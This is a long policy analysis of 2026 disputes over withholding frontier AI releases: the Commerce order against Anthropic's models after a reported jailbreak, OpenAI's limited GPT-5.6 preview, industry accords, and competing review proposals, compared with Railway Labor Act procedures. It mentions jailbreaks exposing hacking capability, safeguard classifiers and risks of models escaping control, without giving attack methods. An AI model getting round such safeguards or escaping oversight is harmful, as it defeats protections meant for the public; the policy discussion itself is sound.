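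In a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these two models and later ones. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company separately offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

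Negotiation ended the dispute but left the facts unresolved. On June 30, Anthropic still maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, but it built the new classifier anyway. Whether Fable was dangerous is partly a factual question, unlike a raise, which a railroad and a union can settle without agreeing about who was right because it depends on what each will accept. Other developers learned little from the settlement about what would make their own models acceptable.

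The government also had the stronger position during the talks. Under Railway Labor Act (RLA) rules, the existing terms would have stayed in force and Fable's users would have kept their access. Instead, the models were offline, so Anthropic lost business every day it held out. The government also had reason to settle, because companies and allies wanted the models back, but it could wait more easily.

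### Questions left open

According to Just Security, the government had not published the order or the reasons for it by mid-June. The public learned Lutnick's legal grounds only because reporters obtained his letter, and even the letter gave little idea of the technical case against Fable.

It was also unclear why the government had acted only against Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, but did not describe the bar. Some observers suspected retaliation. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. The known facts fit either explanation, which is a drawback of acting against one company without published criteria.

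Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, also reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did drive the decision, the company spent more than two weeks fixing the jailbreak when the government's concern was something else.

The standard for reopening was just as vague. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to square with the decision to take Fable offline, although strong safeguards can still have a specific hole. Anthropic conceded that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score four things:

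- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort an attack would still need
- how easily someone could find the technique

If Anthropic's test results are right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first of these.

No court ruled on whether Lutnick had the authority to act. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive cancelled. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Short disputes often end before a judge can decide them, so the Commerce Department could use the same power again before any court has decided whether it is lawful.

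### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos, OpenAI announced three models under the name GPT-5.6. The strongest, Sol, was OpenAI's best model yet at cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. It therefore remained below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

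OpenAI had shown officials the models and its plans before the launch. At the government's request, it began with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put the group at about twenty organizations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance, and that OpenAI described the process as sending names to the government and receiving feedback.

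OpenAI said it did not want this sort of process to become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. It agreed to a short preview because it thought this was the surest route to a wide release while the government was still writing the framework.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7 the company announced that it would release the models to the public on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and a White House official who denied it, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

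The preview lasted thirteen days, less than half the maximum in the executive order. It did less damage than the Fable shutdown because it came before the public release, so nobody lost a tool they were already using.

### The unpublished framework

The order's sixty-day deadline was August 1. Two days later the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

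On August 4 officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Fortune (2026) described the document at that meeting as a "current draft," although it had been announced as complete. The White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that some smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

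The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether a participating developer could still share its models with foreign governments.

There is a fair case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a published test could help attackers and would let developers train models to pass it. Neither reason justifies keeping the deadlines, the agencies' roles or the process for contesting a decision secret.

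### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of six companies: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that each company's main commitments were to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentioned protections against unintended access to computer systems.

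Trump called the accord "morally binding." He planned to name about ten people to watch over it and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The signers acknowledged that turning the steps into law over time might make sense. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

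Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs a research center on the internet and society, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

The accord has little bearing on a disputed release. An auditor checking a company's internal controls might find that the company skipped a safety test, but none of the reported commitments lets anyone outside the company delay a model's release while a disagreement is resolved.

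### Licensing in practice or voluntary cooperation

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can release a product. Critics think the United States acquired such a system for AI in June without passing a law. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing system without consistent rules, firm limits on state power, or transparency. Critics also told Roytburg and Nolan that officials could favor some companies over others because the government had published no criteria and allowed no appeals.

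The administration says developers choose when and how to release their models. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI a green light said these decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that meetings and tests with government experts were voluntary. The official pointed to the executive order's clause on licensing. OpenAI also described its preview as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's shutdown.

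The administration's answer is wrong for Fable and Mythos, because Lutnick's letter explicitly required a license. It is legally correct for GPT-5.6, since nobody ordered OpenAI to wait and the company faced no stated penalty for refusing. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic turn down an informal request. The government issued a binding order the same day, and Anthropic's best models disappeared from the market. A person familiar with the Fable case told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it.

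In June an administration official had also described something close to licensing, telling Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration first. This is difficult to reconcile with the July statement that no permission is required, unless the June official was describing the administration's expectations and the July statement referred only to legal requirements.

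The critics are therefore largely right about models with very strong hacking abilities, but it is less certain that the practice extends to other models. Mayer Brown thought the Commerce Department might be trying to control dangerous hacking output rather than AI models in general, and two cases in one month are a small sample. The government may never contact a company with a weaker model.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defended the improvised process, and both wanted clearer rules for later releases. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all, partly because a few large companies might control the rules, but argued that any intervention should at least follow a predictable process.

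### Which parts of the RLA procedure were present

The RLA itself falls short on two of the points in the table, since mediation has no deadline and courts rarely step in.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Executive order and framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ninety minutes by phone, according to an Anthropic source | OpenAI showed officials its plans before launch | Government access up to 30 days before release to partners | None before a release |
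| Neutral finding | None; government agencies judged the fixes | None; CAISI ran the tests | None; the NSA's director decides which models count | Outside auditors, but only for a company's internal controls |
| Time limit | None | None; OpenAI expected a wide release within weeks | 30 days of access, with no rule for a continuing objection | None |
| Reasons | Legal grounds in a private letter, without technical details | Security concerns, according to press reports | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | No decisions to explain |
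| Appeal | No special procedure; a customer sued, then dropped the case | None announced | No enforceable rights under the order | None announced |

The lack of a neutral party mattered most in the Fable case, where the Commerce Department imposed the controls, its testing center helped judge Anthropic's fixes, and its secretary decided when to lift the controls. In a railroad labor dispute, the equivalent would be one side appointing the emergency board from its own staff.

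The best defense of the government's action is that it needed to act quickly. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, thirty days' notice would have left it usable for longer than the whole dispute lasted. But the Fable order had no expiry date, no public outline of its reasons and no prompt review by someone outside the government, though even an emergency order can include all three.

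## Proposals for who may hold back an AI release

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies involved in the June disputes, had already published plans for a more orderly process when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued his order against Fable 5. OpenAI's plan came out ten days before the order and Anthropic's two days before. Over the next three months, the head of Google DeepMind, a Washington think tank and members of Congress proposed their own. These plans mostly borrow from the regulation of aircraft, medicines and stockbrokers, so the comparison with the Railway Labor Act (RLA) comes from outside them. It is useful because each plan has to specify what the RLA specifies for railroads: who can make the other side wait, for how long, and what happens if they still disagree.

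### A government power to block

Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The rules would cover only those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A covered developer would test its models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the developer's best models, and would publish a review.

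A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place

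The agency could seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, argues that existing state laws, which require developers to publish their safety practices, are no longer enough. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a developer that reports a serious danger and releases the model anyway has still complied with a duty to publish.

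Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue to obtain any remedy, though a temporary order would be available in emergencies and would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and it could not act on its own assessment of risk. Lutnick's order would not have met most of these conditions, because it was not based on an evaluator's finding, did not go through a court and applied to only one company.

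The last restraint creates the plan's main difficulty. If government experts found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency would have no grounds to act on it. The plan therefore depends heavily on good evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that the supply of them is not yet mature. Developers might also look for lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random.

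The framework offers lawmakers a range of options and suggests they could start with a less strict approach, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei as wanting an agency that could block releases from its first day. The framework also sets no waiting period before a release. An evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which could be months old, so a new model might reach the public before any outsider has examined it.

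*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes a stricter version. Before each frontier release, someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the model was safe, and a model judged unsafe could not be released to the public. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

Sexton points out that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology this way. His better argument is that the White House already has a veto over AI releases in practice, as the Fable case showed, so the choice is whether rules govern that veto. He thinks a decision that depends on a developer's relationship with the White House gives customers no assurance that an approved model is safe.

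He leaves open who should decide. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could use classified information easily, but a future president could abuse its power over releases. Licensed private auditors might work faster and be harder for the White House to control, but the companies they audit would pay them.

Sexton wants every decision to block a model to be time-bound and, where possible, reversible. But he doesn't give a time limit or explain what happens if it expires while the reviewers still object. The plan is a cooling-off period if the developer may then release the model, but a licensing system if the reviewers can renew the block.

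### A compulsory review with no veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would also require a government evaluation before the most capable models reach the public, but would let the developer decide whether to release them. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI does not suggest one. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

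This plan is the closest to a Presidential Emergency Board. A neutral body investigates and reports by a fixed date, and the parties then decide what to do. The deadline would prevent a slow or understaffed agency from holding up a product indefinitely, and a developer could not keep a bad result to itself. The RLA's drafters denied mediators the power to judge so that both sides would confide in them, and developers might likewise be more open with testers who could not block a release. The parallel is imperfect, though, because CAISI's findings would become public.

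In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the review would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. If five models arrived at once and CAISI could evaluate only three in time, the other two would be released unreviewed. OpenAI's exception is also broad enough to cover many kinds of delay, so a developer might gain by handing over access or documents late. Congress could fix this by starting the review period only when CAISI had everything it needed.

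Giving a bad report consequences would be harder. A Long Island railroad that refused a board's terms faced a strike, while a developer that ignored CAISI would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized evaluation, but a model with a damning evaluation would still meet that requirement. Khan thinks the other duties would get their force from legal liability for severe harm, and notes that OpenAI reduces liability to a single principle without a workable standard.

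OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do that quickly, but that the tests and definitions the federal system needs would take years, and neither system would work in the meantime. Anthropic would accept overriding state law only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

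In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a third kind of reviewer in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal regulator. The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

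The body would use regularly updated tests to decide which models count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, whether it was developed there or abroad. If the danger became serious enough, the body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

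The main attractions of a private body are expertise and speed. The industry can pay the salaries skilled testers command, and the body can revise its tests every few months without waiting for Congress. Hassabis hoped to have such a body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the effort had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

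One worry is that the companies would pay the body that examines them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. They recommend that only neutral sources fund the writing of safety standards, while the companies pay for shared testing tools. They would also tie each company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that no company could quietly withdraw its money or its access. These protections are sensible, but they need a neutral source of funding, which Hassabis's plan does not have.

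The move from voluntary sharing to a required pass matters more than the thirty days, because a developer that could ignore the body at the first stage could be shut out of the American market indefinitely at the second. Hassabis says little about this move and does not explain who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, or how a developer could challenge a failing result.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

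U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. The bill would let most releases go ahead without a waiting period, but the Commerce Secretary could stop one by finding that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

The bill relies partly on private auditors to warn of catastrophic risks. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The auditor would report at least every six months on how well the developer was controlling catastrophic risks. If the auditor concluded that one of the developer's models posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without an auditor's warning, including against smaller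 frontier developers.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can be imminent even if the harm is not close.

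The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing. The order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

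The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have thirty days from the request to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on the fortieth day, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

A final order would last 90 days and would need a written finding with facts and reasons. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, with a new finding for each renewal. The first two orders could hold back a model for 135 days, and renewals could extend that indefinitely. But the Secretary would have to justify each extension, unlike the National Mediation Board (NMB), which never has to justify keeping a union and a railroad in mediation.

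These rules would have supplied much of what the Fable case lacked. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have to answer a request to lift it within fourteen days, send every order to Congress within three days, and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. An order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on it, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the next version. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could bring ten years in prison.

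The appeal process is weaker. The Secretary, or an official the Secretary chose, would conduct the hearing on the Secretary's own order, although the government would have to show adequate evidence. Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until there was a final one. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The Fable controls lasted eighteen days, so under this bill they would probably have ended before a judge could look at the evidence.

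The bill would also have weakened one of Anthropic's arguments in that dispute, that other public models could do the same things. It exempts information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if they can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

One clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of June, but a future Secretary could argue that the clause did not apply by giving the same reason as Lutnick's letter, which relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models.

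Sexton's main objection is that nobody would have to decide whether to block a model before it reached the public. He also thinks that leaving the order to the Secretary invites delay and political interference. The auditors' incentives would be mixed. Developers would choose their own auditors, and the bill would protect auditors from most lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. But an auditor could lose its license if it failed to flag a serious weakness.

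The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has three sponsors from each party and was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills House committees approved that summer had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

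### Leaving the decision to the developer

The Trump administration officially leaves release decisions to the companies, and neither Executive Order 14409 nor the September accord changed that. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) noted that the accord came as calls for regulation were growing, even inside the industry.

The case against compulsory review is mostly about competition. A developer that has to wait loses customers to rivals that don't, and if those rivals are Chinese, the United States may lose some of its technical lead. Government reviews also tend to slow down over time. Sexton, who supports vetting, admits that new frontier models appear every few months while the Food and Drug Administration can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years before Americans could. Khan adds that compulsory audits and evaluations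 could become a barrier for a startup just as it reached the frontier.

These costs depend heavily on how long the review lasts. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted thirteen days, and a delay that short seems very unlikely to decide a technological race. A rule covering every frontier model sold in the United States would also delay foreign developers there, though not in other markets. Nguyen and colleagues think a trusted certificate could help American models compete abroad against cheaper ones. The competitive argument is much stronger against a review with no time limit.

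The free-speech argument is that software is a form of expression and that the government may not require permission before someone publishes it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption software case, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But the court accepted that the government has more room to regulate code because of what code can do. That reasoning would probably be more helpful to a government trying to restrict a model's hacking abilities than to one that disliked the opinions in its output.

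This position has a drawback for developers, who were not free to release their models in June even though there was no review law. Lutnick used export controls instead, which gave developers fewer protections than the FRONTIER Act would. A company that successfully opposes every review law may therefore still face improvised orders. The position also offers nothing to people who might be harmed by a dangerous release and have no say in it.

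### A ban or a lasting pause

PauseAI, a campaign group, doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a dangerous model acceptable, whereas most of the other plans rely on tests, repairs or further talks to do so. PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group thinks training should never resume if researchers never solve that problem.

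PauseAI proposed a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, to create an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval for large training runs and again for deployment. Individual countries, especially the United States, could start earlier. PauseAI's threshold included any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic later used the same figure to decide which developers must test their models.

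On this view, a short delay mostly postpones the danger. A model held back for 45 or 90 days is no safer unless someone has used the time to fix it. This is a fair criticism of cooling-off periods, which suit disputes where each side can lower its demands. A railroad and a union can settle on a 4.5 percent raise, but there may be no such compromise if nobody knows how to control a system.

PauseAI accepts that countries and companies will not give up a competitive advantage for long if others keep going. To get everyone to stop, it suggests tracking AI chips, inspecting data centers and rewarding whistleblowers. It also expects training to become so cheap that governments might eventually have to limit the publication of new methods and even improvements in computer hardware. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so a pause beginning now would also need rules for the stronger models people already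 use every day.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw AI that is superintelligent or has certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason warned in its headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Narrowing a list of precursor traits to exclude existing products may make it miss the system it is meant to prevent. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

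### Where the positions part

The plans differ first in what they would stop. OpenAI, Hassabis and Sexton would delay public release, and Anthropic's blocking power also targets deployment. An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover a model that a developer uses only internally. PauseAI would intervene before the model existed.

The proposals also differ on who should decide. Amodei and Hassabis both want rules only for the most powerful models, but Axios found that they disagree about whether the government alone should have the final say. OpenAI would let the government examine a model but not overrule its developer. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary alone. The Secretary must consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement or a warning from an auditor.

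The proposals differ most on what happens when time runs out. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer may go ahead if the reviewer misses its deadline, and under the FRONTIER Act an order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Under Hassabis's later stage or PauseAI's treaty, a developer must wait until it has approval. An understaffed reviewer would therefore let dangerous models through under the first two plans and hold up safe ones under the others. The RLA uses both rules. The old terms stay in force during mediation, however long it takes, but both sides are free to act once the final cooling-off period ends.

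| Plan | What triggers it | How long it lasts | Who decides | If time runs out | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of four violations | Until the developer corrects the violation | A government agency, possibly only through a court | A temporary emergency order ends unless a court upholds it | Fast court review |
| Sexton | Any frontier release | A limited time, with no figure given | CAISI or a licensed auditor | Not specified | Not specified |
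| OpenAI | Public release of a highly capable model | A deadline set by Congress, with no figure given | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | The developer may release | Not specified; CAISI cannot block |
| Hassabis | Release of a model that meets set benchmarks | Up to 30 days at the voluntary stage | The developer at first, later the standards body | The developer may release at first; later it needs a pass | Not specified |
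| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | The Commerce Secretary | The order lapses | A department hearing, then a federal court |
| No compulsory review | Nothing | No required wait | The developer | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| PauseAI | Training or deploying a model above the threshold | No end date | An international agency | The pause continues | Not specified |
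| RLA | Notice of a proposed contract change | No limit in mediation, then 30 to about 90 days on the ordinary track | The parties, though the NMB decides when mediation ends | Either side may use self-help | Courts rarely overrule the NMB |

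## What would be frozen, and who could take part

Most plans for AI releases specify when a model must wait. Few explain what must stay the same in the meantime, or whether anyone besides the developer and the reviewer would have a say. The Railway Labor Act (RLA) left a similar gap. It forbids changes to working conditions during a dispute but does not define those conditions, so railroads and unions took the question to court.

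### The Shore Line case

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit & Toledo Shore Line Railroad Co. v. United Transportation Union* (1969). The Shore Line ran fifty miles from Lang Yard in Toledo, Ohio, to a yard near Detroit. For many years all its crews started and ended the day at Lang Yard. When the railroad needed them farther north, it took them there and paid for the trip and the overtime. In 1961 it announced that many crews would have to report to Trenton, Michigan, about 35 miles up the line.

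The railroad dropped the plan and revived it in January 1966, after arbitrators confirmed that nothing in the contract forbade it. The union then proposed a clause banning all such "outlying" assignments, and in June it applied for mediation. During the mediation, the railroad announced that the Trenton assignments would begin on September 26. The union threatened to strike, and each side asked a federal court to stop the other.

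The trial court sided with the union and barred the railroad from creating new outlying assignments at Trenton or anywhere else. The railroad argued that the status-quo obligation covered only conditions written into the contract. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the obligation covers "actual, objective working conditions and practices, broadly conceived," that existed before the dispute and are related to it. Crews had been reporting to Lang Yard, so they would keep reporting there until the procedure ended.

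Black argued mainly that no contract can list every working condition, and that the two sides often leave out the ones they both find tolerable. If a railroad could make a disputed change at once because the contract didn't cover it, the union would have good reason to strike at once too, and Congress passed the Act to prevent strikes. Black also thought the freeze helped bargaining, because a side that wants a quick change will often give something up to end the delay. He kept this reading even though the National Mediation Board (NMB) had taken the railroad's view in several annual reports.

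Conrail's agreement with its unions arguably allowed its drug tests, but the Shore Line's contract did not address the change it wanted to make, and that was not enough to let it go ahead. An AI developer would therefore want an earlier settlement or permit that it could interpret as covering its next model.

Unwritten practices count only if they have lasted long enough, with the workers' knowledge and acquiescence. If crews had been reporting to Trenton for years without complaint, the freeze would have protected the railroad. Justice Harlan, joined by the Chief Justice, wanted a stricter test, under which a practice would count only if the two sides' dealings as a whole implied an understanding about it. Otherwise, he warned, one side could file a notice and tie the other to an arrangement it had always disputed. His test is harder to apply, but it may suit AI better, because outsiders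 often learn what a developer is doing long after it starts.

### When a railroad breaks the freeze

A union's usual remedy is an injunction like the one against the Shore Line. A court can also attach conditions to an order against the union. In the dispute over freight crews in the Fifth Circuit's *Missouri-Kansas-Texas R.R. v. Bhd. of Locomotive Engineers* (1959), a trial court forbade a strike in December 1958 on condition that the railroads restore the status quo. Less than three weeks later, the appeals court suspended the condition. This left the workers worse off than if there had been no freeze, because they still could not strike and the railroads did not have to undo anything.

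Unions also claim the right to strike as soon as a railroad breaks the status quo, without waiting for mediation. Engineers and conductors at the Wheeling & Lake Erie Railway, a regional freight line based in Ohio, did so at noon on November 11, 2026, when about 140 workers walked out. Their union accused the railroad of using managers as conductors, in breach of the contract and a 2013 federal court order. The union said this was a major dispute that allowed an immediate strike (Joyce, 2026, *Strike called today at one of the nation’s largest regional railroads*).

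The World Socialist Web Site's *Wheeling & Lake Erie railroad workers carry out nine-hour strike* (2026), which openly favors the strikers, reported that by about nine that evening the railroad's management had agreed in writing to stop using supervisors for this work, pay the workers who had lost assignments and discipline nobody for striking. Progressive Railroading's *BLET ends 1-day strike at Wheeling & Lake Erie* also reported that the strike was over within a day.

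The railroad had fought harder over the same practice in 2013. After a strike that September, it obtained a temporary injunction against the union, but the court required management to agree not to use supervisors in place of crews. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the railroad's actions had created a major dispute. The "order" in the union's statement seems to have been a condition of the injunction against the union, although that hardly excuses the railroad for ignoring it.

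The union still took a risk by acting before any judge had looked at the 2026 events. If a court had decided that the contract arguably allowed managers to run the trains, the dispute would have been minor and the strike unlawful. The contracts run only through 2026, according to BLET, the engineers' union, so the railroad may soon have a lawful way to seek smaller crews.

People who object to an AI release have no way to stop it within nine hours. A developer's customers can cancel their subscriptions and its engineers can quit, but neither is likely to happen fast enough to stop a launch. A status-quo rule for AI would therefore depend on a court or regulator that could act within days.

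### Four kinds of freeze

The RLA requires advance notice, so the old conditions are normally still in place when the freeze begins. If an AI law did not require notice, a developer could release a model first and then claim it was part of the status quo. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Amazon reported its jailbreak. A rule preserving whatever exists when somebody objects would have kept the model running. But the Court in *Shore Line* required acquiescence before a practice counted as part of the status quo, and two days is very little time for that.

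Who gains from a freeze depends mostly on where the model is when the freeze begins.

| Situation | What the freeze preserves | Whom it favors | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has not released the model | The public's lack of access | Objectors, and rivals with models already on sale | The developer and people who would have used the model |
| Millions of people use the model | Access on the existing terms | The developer, its users and businesses that rely on the model | People the model harms |
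| The developer has published the weights | Very little | Whoever wanted publication | Whoever opposed it |
| The developer uses the model internally while release is on hold | The developer's private use | The developer | Would-be users, and outsiders whom the internal use endangers |

The unreleased model is the closest case to *Shore Line*, but delay hurts an AI developer more than it hurt the railroad. Having crews report at Trenton would probably have been worth about as much to the railroad in 1969 as in 1966, whereas an AI model loses its lead as soon as somebody releases a better one. If a model would stay competitive for six months, a ninety-day freeze would use up half of that time, and mediation as long as a typical railroad's would use up all of it. A freeze can therefore become a veto even if the objector eventually loses.

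A freeze might also have to preserve access that only some companies have. If twenty companies were already using a model when the dispute arose, a rule based on actual practice would let them keep using it while everyone else waited. This would make a pause less disruptive, but it would give those companies a head start over their competitors.

If millions of people already use a model, the freeze should cover its safeguards against misuse as well as access to it. Otherwise the developer could keep the model running but loosen the safeguards during the dispute. A strict freeze would also stop the developer from tightening them, which would be counterproductive if the objection was that the model was unsafe. The RLA's rule for emergency boards allows changes "by agreement," but waiting for agreement could be dangerous when someone has found a new way to misuse a model. An AI rule could let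 the developer add safeguards alone but require consent to remove them. This rule still wouldn't be perfectly neutral, since safeguards sometimes block harmless work.

Businesses also keep building products on a popular model during a dispute, and each new user makes a later withdrawal more disruptive. The railroads similarly gained from the job cuts they had made by the time the 1963 firemen award expired. A fairer freeze might keep existing customers connected but bar new ones, or bar new uses that are part of the dispute. The developer would lose some growth and the objectors would tolerate some risk, so both would have a reason to settle.

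Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Once a developer publishes them, no order can bring the copies back, whereas a judge could send the Shore Line's crews back to Lang Yard at any time after a premature change. A freeze on weights therefore works only if it comes before publication. A later order could still cover the developer's own hosted version and its next release, but it would mostly inconvenience law-abiding customers.

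Wrongly delaying the publication of weights is therefore a much smaller mistake than wrongly publishing them, because a delay deprives researchers and small companies of some months of use, whereas publication is permanent. That is a good argument for longer notice before publishing weights than before offering the same model through a website, where the developer can switch it off. The extra wait would still favor companies that never publish their weights, including the largest American developers, and a domestic rule could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

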